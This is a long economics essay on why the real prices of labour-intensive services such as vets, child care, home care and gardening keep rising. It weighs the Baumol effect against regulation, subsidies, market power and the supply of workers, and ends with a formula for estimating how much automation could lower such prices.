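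Employment also grew in both sectors between 1996 and 2013, almost doubling in vets' practices and rising by about 40 percent in human health care. Richer households spent more on both, to a similar degree. The similarity surprised the economists, who had expected insurance to narrow the spending gap between rich and poor in human health care.

Among 23 dogs that died of lymphoma, average medical spending in the last month of life was 3.5 times its normal level, compared with 2.2 times for 125 older people with the same disease. This is only weak evidence, because the dogs all came from one Californian hospital whose customers were probably well off, but it suggests that people will pay heavily to prolong a life even without insurance.

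Einav and colleagues concluded only that nobody should blame rising health costs solely on insurance and government. Even this conclusion needs some care, because their figure for human health care covers only what households pay, including insurance premiums, and leaves out the large sums that employers and public programmes pay. Only 38 percent of the pet spending went to vets, and half went on buying pets and medical supplies, though the results were similar when they counted vets' bills alone. New treatments may also pass from people to animals, so if generous insurance encouraged companies to invent expensive scans and drugs for people, some of the cost could have reached vets later.

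The study measures spending, so it doesn't show that vets' prices rose, but the *Consumer Price Index* does. According to the *Veterinarian Services Inflation Calculator*, which republishes the official index, vets' prices rose by 5.0 percent a year between 1997 and 2026, while prices in general rose by 2.5 percent. The real price of a vet's services therefore doubled over that period, and it rose by just under half between 1998 and 2012. Households' spending on vets grew roughly as fast as their pet spending overall, so higher prices probably account for most of the growth in vets' bills.

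Hospital prices have risen by about 5.3 percent a year since the end of 1996, only slightly faster than vets' prices. Doctors' fees have risen more slowly than either. They have gone up by a third since 2010, while vets' prices have slightly more than doubled. Regulation can hold prices down as well as push them up, and that may be one reason for the difference. Medicare, the federal health programme for older Americans, sets the fees it pays doctors, but no such programme sets vets' fees.

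The price index for vets is less precise than most. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table 7. Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers (CPI-U)* (2026) lists it as based on a substantially smaller sample and gives a standard error of 1.1 percentage points for a 12-month change. An error of that size could badly distort a single year's figure but has little effect on an average over 29 years.

Vets also seem to have the slow productivity growth that Andreessen attributes to regulation. Output per hour in their practices fell 8.3% from 2017 to 2022, according to *Labor Productivity for Professional, Scientific, and Technical Services* in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database. That period is short and includes a pandemic, and the figure doesn't capture improvements in treatment. Still, lighter regulation has not produced an obvious boom in productivity.

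Comparing vets with doctors cannot rule out the effect of licensing, because both professions require licences. According to Helland and Tabarrok, vets' real incomes doubled between 1960 and 2016, growing more slowly than physicians' but faster than the average American's. Licensing might have contributed to both professions' gains, but so might the rising value of skilled work everywhere. Investors have also bought many veterinary practices, which GBH (2025) mentions alongside the Baumol effect as a reason for higher bills.

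Some economists think the level of prices or spending matters more than its growth rate. The Independent Institute's *Why are CAT Scans Cheaper for Cats than Humans?* argues that cats' scans are cheaper because owners usually pay for them. In an earlier comparison of pet and human medicine, which the economist Bryan Caplan discusses on Econlib, Andrew Biggs distinguished excessive spending from fast growth in spending and still blamed government for the excess. These arguments are compatible with the findings of Einav and colleagues, because insurance may make every scan much more expensive without making its price rise faster each year.

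### Services with few rules

Vets are only one case, and their licences complicate it. The next table adds services that almost anyone may legally provide. Each rate is the growth in a service's price relative to overall consumer prices.

| Service | Main regulation | Period | Real price change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vets | Licences | 1997–2026 | +2.4% |
| Medical care services | Licences, hospital rules, public payment rules | 1982–84 to 2026 | +1.6% |
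| Day care and preschool | Staffing ratios, training rules | 1990–2026 | +1.3% |
| Pet services other than vets | Few | 1997–2026 | +1.1% |
| Car maintenance and repair | Few | 1947–2026 | +0.7% |
| Domestic help | Few | 1997–2024 | +0.5% |
| Internet service | Telecommunications rules | 1997–2026 | −2.8% |

The rate for medical care combines FRED's *Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers* with the all-items figure for May 2026 from Trading Economics.

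Every labour-intensive service in the table became more expensive, whether or not it was heavily regulated. This fits poorly with the theory that technology can cut prices wherever government doesn't intervene. Few American states require a licence to repair cars, for example, yet repair prices have risen faster than general inflation since 1947, according to the calculator *Car maintenance inflation, 1947–2026*. In the year to July 2026, they rose by 6.6 percent, according to FRED, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported general inflation of 3.4 percent.

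But the services with few rules also had the smallest price increases. Pay must explain part of this, because vets and doctors are graduates, and graduates' earnings have risen much faster than those of cleaners or mechanics. Day care is a better test of the effect of regulation, since its workers, like cleaners and mechanics, are not highly paid.

Pet services such as boarding and grooming are the closest match to child care. Looking after a dog for the day has much in common with looking after a child, but with far fewer rules. From 1997 to 2026, prices rose by 3.6 percent a year for pet services (*Pet Services Inflation Calculator*) and 3.8 percent a year for child care (*Day Care And Preschool Inflation Calculator*). The latest 12-month increases are also close, at 5.1 percent for pet services in the year to February 2026 (Fortune, 2026) and 5.2 percent for child care in the year to September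 2025 (Fortune, 2025). However, the months differ, and this pet services figure includes vets.

Regulation could explain more of the rise in day care prices if the benchmark is domestic help rather than pet services. Between 1998 and 2024, the price of domestic help rose by 3.1 percent a year, according to the *Domestic Services Inflation Calculator*, while the price of day care rose by 3.8 percent. If regulation caused the whole difference, it would explain about half of the real increase in the price of day care, compared with about a sixth when pet services are the benchmark.

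Day care prices pulled ahead of domestic help prices entirely before 2010. From 1998 to 2010, day care prices rose by 71 percent and domestic help prices by 42 percent. From 2010 to 2024, they rose by 53 percent and 56 percent. The Washington Examiner's *Deregulate to make childcare affordable again* (2026) blames child-care regulation for the recent increases, but that explanation would also need to account for why domestic help prices rose just as fast.

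Schools and colleges provide a looser comparison. Most American schools are government-run and face little competition, while colleges compete for students and charge them fees. Helland and Tabarrok find that costs per student rose at comparable rates in both, and across public, non-profit and for-profit institutions. This is stronger evidence against a lack of competition as the cause than against regulation, because governments regulate and subsidise all of these institutions to some extent.

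Some heavily regulated products have also become cheaper. New cars must meet detailed rules on safety and emissions, yet their real price has halved since 1950. The *Internet Services Inflation Calculator* puts the price of internet service 12 percent lower in 2026 than in 1997 before adjusting for inflation, a real fall of more than half. Neither product is labour-intensive, and the labour share of cost distinguishes rising prices from falling ones better than the amount of regulation does.

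Air travel is a more complicated case. Airlines still operate under strict safety rules, yet their fares have fallen modestly in real terms. Helland and Tabarrok note that fares fell especially after deregulation in the late 1970s, when aircraft were no longer gaining much speed or capacity. Removing a rule can therefore lower prices even without much new technology, depending on the rule.

### Counting federal rules

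Helland and Tabarrok also looked for an effect of regulation across their 139 industries. They used RegData, a project of the market-oriented Mercatus Center that uses the text of the Code of Federal Regulations to estimate how much of it applies to each industry each year. They compared the growth of each industry's rules from 1987 to 2016 with the growth of its prices. If regulation were driving prices up, whether by raising costs directly or by slowing productivity, the industries that gained the most rules should have had the largest price increases. They found little sign of this pattern.

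The result is evidence against the idea that new federal rules explain the broad pattern of American prices. It is weaker evidence about any one service, because the count covers only federal text. States issue most occupational licences and set the staffing ratios for nurseries, so a state could double the number of carers a nursery must employ without changing RegData. A count of text also cannot measure how severe a rule is, since one sentence that fixes the number of staff may cost more to comply with than a hundred pages on record-keeping.

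The test also compares growth in regulation with growth in prices, so it is least able to detect long-standing rules that prevent labour saving, which matter most for automation. Suppose a state set a staffing ratio for nurseries in 1980 and has never changed it. The amount of regulation has not grown since 1987, so the test would predict no effect on price growth, even though the rule may have stopped nurseries from saving labour in every one of those years.

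Helland and Tabarrok expect studies of particular regulations in particular industries to find important effects, and they describe subway construction as a case that the Baumol effect clearly fails to explain. New York and Los Angeles pay between two and ten times as much to build a subway line as cities in other developed countries. Helland and Tabarrok blame union contracts that require inefficient staffing and construction methods, and a legal system that gives opponents many chances to block a project. Home building employs some of the same trades under looser arrangements, and its real cost has risen by only about 40 percent since 1950.

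### Rules that raise a price once

How a rule affects a price trend depends on whether the cost it adds keeps growing. Many rules have only a level effect: they raise the price once. Suppose the real price of a service is rising by 1.5 percent a year when a new rule adds 20 percent to its cost. If buyers bear the full cost, the price jumps by 20 percent and then goes back to rising by 1.5 percent a year.

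A new rule that raises prices once, by about 20 percent, adds about 0.6 percentage points a year to the average trend over 30 years, or about 0.3 over 60 years. For such rules alone to keep prices rising by 1.5 percent a year, the government would have to introduce another one every 12 years. A forecaster can look for price jumps near the dates of new laws. Helland and Tabarrok found no such jump in American education, where costs have risen slowly and steadily for a century.

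Most studies find that unions raise teachers' pay by about 5 percent. That may explain why teachers earn 5 percent more than similar workers, but not why their pay has risen for decades. Medical negligence law has a similarly limited effect. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a wide-ranging reform of that law would lower health costs by 0.5 percent, or about $50 per person. At the growth rates of recent decades, costs would return to their old level within a few months of the reduction.

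Administrative costs show how large a level effect must be to explain a long trend. American health spending rose from about $1,000 a person in 1950 to about $10,000. Helland and Tabarrok suppose that administration took 10 percent of the total in 1950 and that all other costs merely doubled. Administration would then have to take 82 percent of health spending today to explain the rest of the increase, which is not credible. American doctors each employ twice as many administrators as Canadian doctors, so paperwork may well explain why health care is expensive without explaining much of the growth in spending.

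Occupational licences also usually raise a price once, without making it grow faster afterwards. By keeping some people out of a trade, a licence can raise the pay of those already in it. If it raises pay by 10 percent in a service where labour is 70 percent of cost, the price rises by 7 percent. After that, the price grows at its old rate unless the licence becomes steadily harder to get. Nearly every American state requires barbers to have a licence, yet their real incomes have hardly risen since 1960, so a licence does not by itself make pay grow.

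Limits on what nurses may do have much the same effect. When the law reserves a task for doctors, patients pay for a doctor's time even if a nurse could do the task just as well. If a nurse costs half as much per hour and takes equally long, letting nurses do the task would halve its labour cost. But nurses' pay grew about as fast as physicians' between 1960 and 2016, so the labour cost would have grown at about the same rate whoever did the work. On those figures, the restriction made treatment more expensive throughout the period but had almost no effect on the trend.

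### Rules that raise a price every year

A staffing-ratio rule can have a growth effect, meaning that it changes how fast the price rises. The rule fixes the number of children per worker, which is the nursery's labour productivity. Whenever pay rises, the cost of caring for each child rises too, because the nursery cannot offset the increase by having each worker look after more children.

In a hypothetical nursery, labour is 70 percent of cost and real pay grows by 1.5 percent a year, while the real price of other inputs stays the same. New equipment would let each carer safely look after 1 percent more children every year. The table shows the nursery's real price under three sets of rules, where 100 is the starting price without any rule.

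| Rule | Start | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 100 | 104 | 107 | 111 |
| A rule that adds 20 percent to cost | 120 | 124 | 129 | 133 |
| A fixed staffing ratio | 100 | 111 | 124 | 139 |

The fixed ratio adds no cost at first because the nursery already employs the staff it requires. After 30 years, care costs 25 percent more than it would have without any rule, and the gap is still widening. By then, each carer could safely look after a third more children than the law allows.

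A staffing ratio can also raise the level of the price if it requires more staff than the nursery would otherwise employ. The economist Emily Oster describes a centre for 12 infants that opens for 11 hours a day and has one carer for every four children. That comes to 165 hours of work over a five-day week, or nearly 14 hours per child. With five children per carer, it would be 11 hours per child. This would cut labour by 20 percent, and total cost by 14 percent if labour is again 70 percent of the total.

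Relaxing the rule could save at most that 14 percent, because parents may want the extra staff anyway. Bourne, in *Why Is Childcare Expensive?*, argues that richer parents look for care with plenty of staff and well-qualified carers. In a prosperous suburb, nurseries might keep four infants per carer even if the law allowed six, in which case relaxing the rule would save nothing. Child care costs more in American states with stricter rules on staffing, group sizes and training, but if those states are also richer, some of the difference comes from higher wages and more demanding parents.

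A forecaster can test whether a staffing rule is binding by comparing actual staffing with the legal minimum. If most nurseries employ exactly the minimum, the rule is probably keeping staff numbers up. If they employ more, it is probably making little difference, at least until technology reduces the number of staff that parents want.

### When an old rule starts to matter

A staffing ratio holds productivity back only if productivity could otherwise rise. In the hypothetical nursery, new equipment let each carer look after more children every year. Without that equipment, the price would have reached 139 after 30 years with or without the rule. Real nurseries have been in roughly that position so far, since no machine could comfort an infant or watch over a room of toddlers. The rule may have made their prices higher, but prices grew over time because wages rose.

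If machines become able to do part of the work, the same rule will start to determine the price. Regulation can therefore explain little of a past trend and still determine whether automation changes it. The evidence from pets, car repair and housework counts against Andreessen's account of the past, but it doesn't settle whether the forecast about AI is right.

The forecast depends on what each rule requires. Some rules specify a result, such as working brakes or clean premises, and a provider may use machines to achieve it. Others specify people, such as one carer for every four infants or a licensed doctor to sign each report. Helland and Tabarrok noted in 2019 that AI was already more accurate than physicians at reading some medical images. If the law still requires a radiologist to check every image, software can shorten the check but cannot remove it. A staffing ratio leaves even less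 room, because the required number of staff stays the same however much time software saves. Forecasts about robots in care homes also depend on which kind of rule applies.

Andreessen overstates his case when he claims that AI is illegal in most of the economy, because many services on the expensive side of the chart have no rule against it. Virginia Tech, a large public university, moved its introductory mathematics courses into a 24-hour computer lab. Helland and Tabarrok quote a 2012 newspaper report that four instructors, none of them professors, led seven courses there for 8,000 students a year. Students passed at higher rates than before. No law prevented the change, although education is one of Andreessen's main examples of a sector closed to technology.

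Rules can also change, as airline regulation did, so a forecast for a regulated service must estimate when legislators will act as well as when the technology will be ready. Kennel and nursery prices have followed almost the same trend since 1997. But if a machine could safely do half the work of watching the animals or children, a kennel could cut its staff within weeks, while a nursery already at its legal minimum would have to wait for the state to change the required ratio of staff to children.

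## Checking subsidies, market power and the supply of workers

A kennel that replaces half its staff with machines will probably cut its fee if customers can easily compare it with other kennels, but may keep the saving if they can't. Weak competition, public money and a shortage of workers can each change a price even when productivity and regulation stay the same. In the accounting identity for price growth, weak competition raises the markup and a shortage of workers raises pay. Public money can raise both, and it also changes the buyer's share of the cost.

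### Subsidies

A subsidy increases demand, and its effect on the price depends on how easily providers can expand. Suppose a government gives parents $10 towards a day of nursery care that costs $100. The nursery's price then rises by about

$10 × *d* / (*d* + *e*)

Here *d* is the percentage by which demand falls when parents' own cost rises by 1 percent, and *e* is the percentage by which supply grows when the nursery's price rises by 1 percent. If *d* is 0.5 and *e* is 1.5, the price rises by $2.50 and parents save $7.50. If nurseries cannot find more carers, *e* is zero, so the price rises by the full $10 and parents save nothing.

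Subsidies therefore raise prices most where something restricts supply. The economist Arnold Kling, in *Tabarrok and the Baumol effect, reconsidered*, suggests that subsidies and restricted supply together account for much of the high price of health care and education. Bryan Caplan made a similar case on Econlib in 2019. He accepts Helland and Tabarrok's facts but thinks they misread them. He argues that if governments had not spent so much more on schools and health care, demand for teachers and nurses would have grown less, and so would their pay. He doubts that the Baumol effect explains even half of the price rise, and thinks prices could easily halve if customers paid the whole cost themselves.

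A fall that large would require either very rigid supply or a collapse in demand. If *e* is 1, prices halve only if the amount of teaching and care also halves, whereas if *e* is 0.2, a 13 percent cut would be enough. Supply is usually more flexible over decades, because people have time to train, but licences and immigration law can keep it rigid.

Tabarrok replied that health prices did not start rising much faster after the United States introduced Medicare. Caplan answered that without Medicare their growth would have slowed. That may be true, but nobody can check it from the price series alone. Caplan also objects to the assumption that only a growing cause can explain a growing price. A staffing ratio can make a price grow faster, for example, even if the ratio stays fixed, and public funding could work the same way. If patients pay a small, constant share of the bill, they have little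 reason to refuse each new and more expensive treatment.

Kling concedes that health spending has grown at about the same rate in most developed countries, though their health systems differ greatly. This counts against explanations specific to American policy. But patients in most of these countries pay little of the cost directly, so third-party payment may still explain the growth.

Services without subsidies are better evidence. Kling also concedes that vets' prices have risen faster than those of human health care, without public money. Tabarrok, in a reply that Caplan quotes, adds that shoe repair, tailoring, dry cleaning and hairdressing became more expensive while shoes and clothes became cheaper. Subsidies cannot explain any of these increases, so a forecaster should expect labour-intensive services to become more expensive even without subsidies.

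Subsidies, market power and the supply of workers may still explain why health care and education prices rose so much more than hairdressing prices. Kling's strongest point is that prices in both sectors have outpaced wages, which cannot happen in the simple Baumol model if all workers earn the same. Helland and Tabarrok attribute the difference to faster growth in graduates' pay. Kling replies that public money and credential rules helped raise that pay.

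Helland and Tabarrok thought it significant that costs had risen at similar rates in public and private schools. Caplan disputes this comparison too. In another Econlib essay, he argues that free public schools eliminate the cheaper kind of private school, because few parents will pay the full cost of a school that is only slightly better than a free one. The private schools that survive must stay much better than public schools. When public schools add sports or specialist teachers, private schools have to add them too, so costs rise in both, whatever the original cause. His argument is a good reason to give the comparison little weight.

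Caplan proposes testing whether prices rose most in industries where government pays a larger share of the bill, or where government funding has grown most. He expects both tests to support his theory if industries are weighted by size. But health care and education, the two cases that suggested the theory, would then dominate the result. A more informative test would compare the same service across states whose public funding grew at different rates. If subsidies drive prices, staff pay and providers' total income per customer should have risen fastest where funding grew most. If the Baumol effect drives prices, both should have risen at similar rates in states with similar overall wage growth.

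The economist David Henderson, commenting on Caplan's reply, pointed to laser eye surgery, which has little subsidy or insurance coverage. Another commenter said its price had fallen over 20 years. That fits Caplan's view, but the Baumol effect does not predict a large price rise here either, because a machine does much of the surgery.

The two sides also disagree about AI. Tabarrok does not expect the old price trends to reverse until robots and AI raise productivity faster in services than in manufacturing. Caplan predicts that even then education "will barely change, and health care change only modestly", because publicly funded providers have little incentive to cut costs and old rules limit what they can do.

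Even where providers cut costs, who benefits depends on the funding formula. Suppose a nursery place costs $1,000 a month, of which the government pays $800 and parents pay $200. Software then reduces the cost by $100. If the government keeps paying $800, the parents' fee halves to $100. If it cuts its payment to $700, the fee stays at $200. A consumer price index would show a 50 percent fall in the first case and no change in the second, although the nursery's costs fell by 10 percent in both.

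### Market power

Sellers have market power when they can charge well above cost without losing many customers. Market power can raise a price for several years but is unlikely to explain a trend that lasts for decades. If a rising markup were the only reason a real price grew by 1.5 percent a year, a firm that began by charging 10 percent above cost would be charging 72 percent above cost after 30 years, and profits that large would be easy to notice.

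Helland and Tabarrok looked at whether prices are affected by industry concentration, the share of an industry's sales held by a few large firms. In a passage that Caplan quotes on Econlib, they conclude that "neither regulation nor concentration does much to explain long-run changes in prices". But concentration is only a rough guide to market power. An investigation of British vets found weak competition even where customers had several practices to choose from.

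The Competition and Markets Authority investigated British vets from May 2024 to March 2026. The law regulates individual vets, who need licences, but not the companies that own most practices, and no public health service pays for pets' treatment. According to the authority's *Summary of final report* (2026), vets' average prices rose by 63 percent between January 2016 and December 2023, while consumer prices rose by 32 percent. The real price rose by 23 percent, or 2.7 percent a year, close to the long-run rate for American vets.

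Some of the price increase came from higher pay. Practices told the Authority that they had struggled to recruit vets since Brexit, that more vets now worked part time and that the pandemic had brought them more pets to treat. But higher pay could explain at most about half of the increases at the six large veterinary groups, which did not supply well-quantified evidence of other rising costs.

The accounting identity gives a rough idea of how much remains to be explained. Suppose the groups' prices rose by the same 63 percent and pay explains half of that growth. Suppose also that other inputs make up half of the groups' costs and their prices rose in line with general inflation. The markup must then have risen by about 11 percent to explain the rest, unless productivity fell or treatment improved.

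The Authority's other evidence also points to higher markups. Over a sustained period, four of the six groups had earned profits well above their cost of capital, the return that investors require. Four years after at least three of the groups took over independent practices, average prices were 9 percent higher than the practices' earlier trend implied. Better service did not fully explain this, and customers of the large groups were less satisfied with quality than customers of independents. In internal documents, some groups linked price increases to an expectation that pet owners would not go elsewhere.

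The comparison with earlier trends is more reliable than the simple price gap between the groups and independents. Average prices at five of the groups were 18.3 percent higher than at independents in 2023 and 2024, but that figure is not adjusted for differences in quality or cost.

Still, market power probably explains only a small part of the 23 percent real increase. The large groups' share of practices grew from 10 percent in 2013 to about 60 percent. Even if every practice that joined a group had become 9 percent more expensive, the national average price would have risen by less than 5 percent. The Authority estimates that weak competition costs pet owners about £1 billion over five years. That is about £200 million a year, or 3 percent of the £6.7 billion they spent in 2024.

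Few customers could compare veterinary practices, and this was a bigger problem than local monopolies. At 89 percent of practices, customers could choose between at least four competitors, including the one they already used. But when the Authority began its work, only 16 percent of practices had any prices on their websites. Fewer than half of the large groups' customers knew that their practice belonged to a group. Online pharmacies sold common medicines for 50 to 60 percent less than vets did, yet only 26 percent of owners whose pets needed continuing medication bought it online. This may be one reason why Helland and Tabarrok found so little effect of concentration, since a count of firms does not show whether customers can compare them.

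The Authority's remedies therefore concentrate on giving pet owners information. Practices must publish price lists, disclose who owns them and give written estimates for treatments over £500. They must also tell owners that medicines may be cheaper online, and they cannot charge more than £21 for a prescription. The Competition and Markets Authority's *Veterinary services for household pets* records that these rules became law on 22 September 2026. The first rules will apply to larger businesses from 23 December, so the remedies cannot yet have affected prices. If market power was important, vets' prices should rise more slowly than their costs once owners can compare practices.

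Some large veterinary groups used their buying power to get medicines more cheaply, but the Competition and Markets Authority found that they did not pass the savings on to pet owners. This finding is the most relevant to automation because the groups might treat savings from AI in the same way. Software that writes clinical notes or reads X-rays could reduce a practice's costs without lowering its prices.

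### The supply of workers

A service also becomes more expensive when fewer people are available to do the work, because employers have to raise pay. This is the likely cause if the workers' pay rises relative to similar jobs while the hours they work fall. If growing demand caused the shortage, hours rise instead, as they may for electricians when data centres compete with households to hire them.

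Immigration provides some of the best evidence. Patricia Cortes (2008), in *The Effect of Low-Skilled Immigration on U.S. Prices*, compared price changes across American cities that had received different numbers of low-skilled immigrants. Immigrants may choose booming cities where prices are already rising, which would hide their effect on prices. Cortes therefore predicted arrivals from where earlier immigrants from the same country had settled, a pattern unrelated to current local conditions.

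A 10 percent increase in low-skilled immigrants' share of the workforce, for example from 10 to 11 percent, lowered the prices of services such as cleaning and gardening by 2 percent. Prices probably fell because wages did. Wages fell much more for low-skilled immigrants already in the country than for low-skilled natives.

If the same relationship held for larger changes, doubling the share would lower these prices by about 13 percent. That would cancel about 28 years of real price growth in domestic help, which has averaged 0.5 percent a year. Immigration may therefore have hidden part of the Baumol effect in cleaning and gardening. The relationship also gives some support to Caplan's argument that immigration law affects labour-intensive services more than factories, because it restricts labour more tightly than other inputs.

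A fall in the number of immigrant workers may explain only part of some recent price increases. In the year to September 2025, the price of caring for older and disabled people at home rose by 11.6 percent and the price of gardening by 13.9 percent, while consumer prices overall rose by 3 percent. *The U.S. Care Affordability Crisis*, by the economist Nancy Folbre in Dollars & Sense, attributes the increases to immigration policy and budget cuts. Deportations, threats of deportation and reduced entry left fewer immigrants to do the work. The budget cuts reduced eligibility for Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, so families had to pay more of the cost of care.

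Folbre has some good evidence for the effect of deportations on the workforce. Secure Communities, an earlier programme that began in 2008, affected some places more than others. Researchers who compared those places found that the programme tended to reduce the supply of paid workers in nursing homes, child care and home care. Their studies support the claim that deportations reduce the supply of care workers, but do not show how much of the 2025 price increases came from deportations.

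The timing of price rises in home care does not fit a growing shortage of carers well. Prices rose by 7 percent in September 2025, a record for one month according to KION, a Californian broadcaster. They had therefore risen by only about 4.3 percent over the previous eleven months. In 2024, before the new deportation policy, the annual average rose by 9.9 percent, according to *Elderly care priced at $10,000 in 2005 $17,428.23 in 2025*, which republishes official data. A growing shortage should have raised prices more steadily, though it could cause a sudden jump if agencies revise their fees once a year.

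Some of the jump may be noise. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives a standard error of 2.3 percentage points for a 12-month change in home care prices, so the true increase could plausibly have been from 7 to 16 percent. The gardening figure is more precise, with a range of about 11 to 17 percent.

Budget cuts could raise families' fees suddenly, but Folbre expected most of the cuts' effect to come later. A forecaster could check whether cuts explain a jump in fees by comparing the fees with agencies' total income per hour of care. If only the fees jumped, the cause was probably a loss of public money. If both jumped, the agencies' costs or markups must have risen.

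Deportations are a better explanation for price increases in gardening, which has few rules and little public funding, and where many undocumented immigrants work. Annual price growth rose from 5.7 percent in 2024 to about 10 percent in 2025, according to provisional figures in *Gardening and lawncare services priced at $20 in 1997$57.91 in 2025*. But prices had also risen by 9.4 percent in 2023, so increases of this size did not begin with the deportations.

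Cortes's estimate suggests that deportations were not the only cause. For them to explain the whole price increase relative to general inflation, the low-skilled immigrant share of the workforce would have had to fall by about a third for home care and two-fifths for gardening. Losses that large within a year would be extraordinary. However, a sudden loss may raise prices more than Cortes's estimate implies, because employers have less time to adjust. Some immigrants may also have stayed away from work without leaving the country.

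Child care is another useful comparison because immigrants also make up a large share of its workforce. Its price rose only 5.2 percent in the same year. House cleaning would be a closer match to gardening, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026) for October gives no figure for domestic services.

By autumn 2026, the rapid increases had stopped. Between July and October, home care prices rose by 0.8 percent and gardening prices fell by 0.7 percent, while consumer prices rose by 1.1 percent before seasonal adjustment. Three months is a short period, and gardening prices may vary with the season.

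Home care agencies' own prices have also risen slowly. FRED's *Producer Price Index by Industry*, which tracks what the agencies receive, rose from 171.4 in September 2025 to 172.5 in January 2026. Another FRED index, with the same title and base year but a different code, was 174.0 in October 2026. If it continues the first index, agencies' prices rose by 1.5 percent in 13 months. This slow rise gives no sign of a worsening shortage, but public programmes set many of the agencies' fees and may have kept them from rising with costs.

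A forecaster should therefore not extend the 2025 increases into the future. The loss of workers probably raised gardening prices, but its effect on home care prices is much less certain. A single loss of workers raises prices once, but prices would keep rising if the workforce shrank every year. Either would make machines worth buying sooner, because each hour of labor they save would cost more. If the workers returned, prices could fall without any automation.

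Several causes can act on one price, as they did for British vets, so a forecaster should check for each of them.

| Cause | Sign in the data | What it implies for automation |
|---|---|---|
| Slow productivity growth | Hours per customer stay level while pay keeps up with other wages | Saving hours can lower the price |
| Regulation | Staffing stays at the legal minimum, or the price jumps after a new law | Savings may have to wait until the rule changes |
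| Subsidies | Staff pay and providers' income rise most where public funding grows; fees jump when funding falls | The funding formula decides whether buyers or the government benefit |
| Market power | Prices outpace costs, and profits stay above the cost of capital | Owners may keep much of the saving |
| Fewer workers | Pay rises relative to similar jobs while hours worked fall | Machines pay for themselves sooner, but prices may also fall if workers return |

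## Calculating how far automation can lower a price

Machines that save hours can lower the price of a labour-intensive service, but pay usually rises while providers install them. A forecaster has to set the saving against the pay rise, and four numbers are enough for a first estimate:

- *L* is the labour share of cost today.
- *a* is the automated share, the part of today's working hours that machines or software take over by the forecast date.
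- *m* is the real cost of the machine for each hour it replaces, as a fraction of what that hour of labour costs today.
- *w* is the growth in workers' real pay by the forecast date.

The new real cost of the service divided by its old cost is

(1 − *L*) + *L* × (1 − *a*) × (1 + *w*) + *L* × *a* × *m*

The term 1 − *L* covers rent, equipment and other inputs, whose prices rise with general inflation in this simple version. The middle term is pay for the hours people still work, and the last term is the cost of the machines.

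Suppose a service costs $100, of which $70 is labour, and real pay rises by 20 percent. Without automation, labour rises to $84 and the total to $114. If machines take over a fifth of the hours, at 30 percent of what that labour cost before the pay rise, the remaining labour costs $67.20, the machines cost $4.20 and everything else still costs $30, for a total of $101.40.

| Hours automated | Cost compared with today | Cost compared with no automation |
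|---|---|---|
| None | +14% | 0 |
| 20% | +1.4% | −11% |
| 22% | 0 | −12% |
| 50% | −17.5% | −28% |
| All | −49% | −55% |

To keep its cost level, a service must automate a share of its hours equal to *w* / (1 + *w* − *m*), which is 0.2 / 0.9 = 22 percent here. The result doesn't depend on the labour share, because the pay rise and the saving are both proportional to labour cost. If real pay grows by 1.5 percent a year, it takes about 12 years to rise by 20 percent, so the service has to automate a little under 2 percent of its hours each year.

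The last two columns compare the future price with today's price and with what the price would have been without automation. Arguments about whether AI will make a service cheaper often confuse these comparisons. If automation removed a fifth of the hours, a customer comparing bills would see a small increase and might think the machines had failed, even though the service would cost 11 percent less than it would have without them. A forecast should give both figures, because only the comparison with today can be checked directly against a price index.

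Automation that stops mostly lowers the level of a price rather than its growth rate. After machines take over half the hours, the other half still gets more expensive as pay rises. If real pay rose by another 20 percent twice, the cost would climb from $82.50 back to about $101 about 25 years after the machines arrived.

### What goes into *a* and *m*

A machine's cost per hour depends heavily on how many hours it works. Suppose a robot costs $9,000 a year, including upkeep, and a worker costs $20 an hour. If the robot replaces 1,500 hours of work a year, it costs $6 an hour and *m* is 0.3. If it replaces only 500 hours, because it stands idle between jobs, it costs $18 an hour and *m* is 0.9. The service would then have to automate two-thirds of its hours just to keep its price from rising.

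*m* can also exceed 1. In June 2026, Fortune's *Automation* page quoted an executive at the chip company Nvidia as saying that computing cost far more than employees. A chip company's computing bill is a poor guide to the cost of using software to write up a nursery's records, but a forecaster shouldn't assume that software is nearly free.

The value of *m* also varies across hours of work. The Commonplace (2026) summarises a model by Wensu Li, Neil Thompson and colleagues in which each gain in an AI system's accuracy costs more than the last, so it is often cheapest to keep people for part of the work. Suppose *m* is 0.3 for the first 20 percent of hours and 0.9 for the next 30 percent. Automating half the hours then lowers the cost by 5 percent, compared with 17.5 percent in the table.

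The automated share, *a*, is even harder to estimate. Adding up the tasks that AI can do will usually overstate it. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, found that AI tends to take over neighbouring steps in a chain, and that jobs whose AI-ready steps are scattered have less of their work automated. A home carer may save little time by having AI write visit notes if each note takes only two minutes and falls between hands-on tasks. Checking also takes time, so if a worker spends 15 minutes checking what a machine did in place of an hour's work, only 45 minutes count towards *a*. Laws and customers' preferences can also keep *a* below what the technology allows.

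### From cost to price

The formula gives a cost, and the price depends on how much of any change in cost providers pass on to buyers. Suppose the price equals the cost at the start and providers pass on pay rises in full. Automating half the hours saves $31.50 on a service that would otherwise have cost $114. If providers pass on the whole saving, the price falls to $82.50. If they pass on only half, the price is $98.25, barely below today's price, and the service has to automate 44 percent of its hours just to keep the price from rising.

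When all providers in a competitive market adopt the same machine, buyers and providers share the saving as they would share a subsidy. Buyers get roughly *e* / (*d* + *e*) of it, where *d* and *e* are again the responses of demand and supply to price. A textbook monopolist with constant costs and a straight-line demand curve passes half of the saving on to buyers.

A provider that automates alone may keep most of the gain for a while, because its rivals' higher costs still keep the market price up. Savings on overheads also reach buyers more slowly than savings on the cost of serving each extra customer, which give the provider an immediate reason to compete for more business.

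Forecasters can check an assumption of low pass-through by calculating the profit it implies. At half pass-through, the service sells for $98.25 and costs $82.50 to provide, so its owners earn 19 percent above cost, where they had earned nothing extra before. That profit would attract new providers unless something kept them out. A forecaster who assumes low pass-through for decades should be able to explain what would keep new providers out for that long.

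### Weak links

Once machines are fairly cheap, further cuts in their cost save the buyer little. In the half-automated service, free machines would lower the cost only from $82.50 to $72. The remaining $72 pays for people's work and other inputs. The tasks that people still do are weak links, meaning tasks that the service needs and that stay slow or costly while others are automated.

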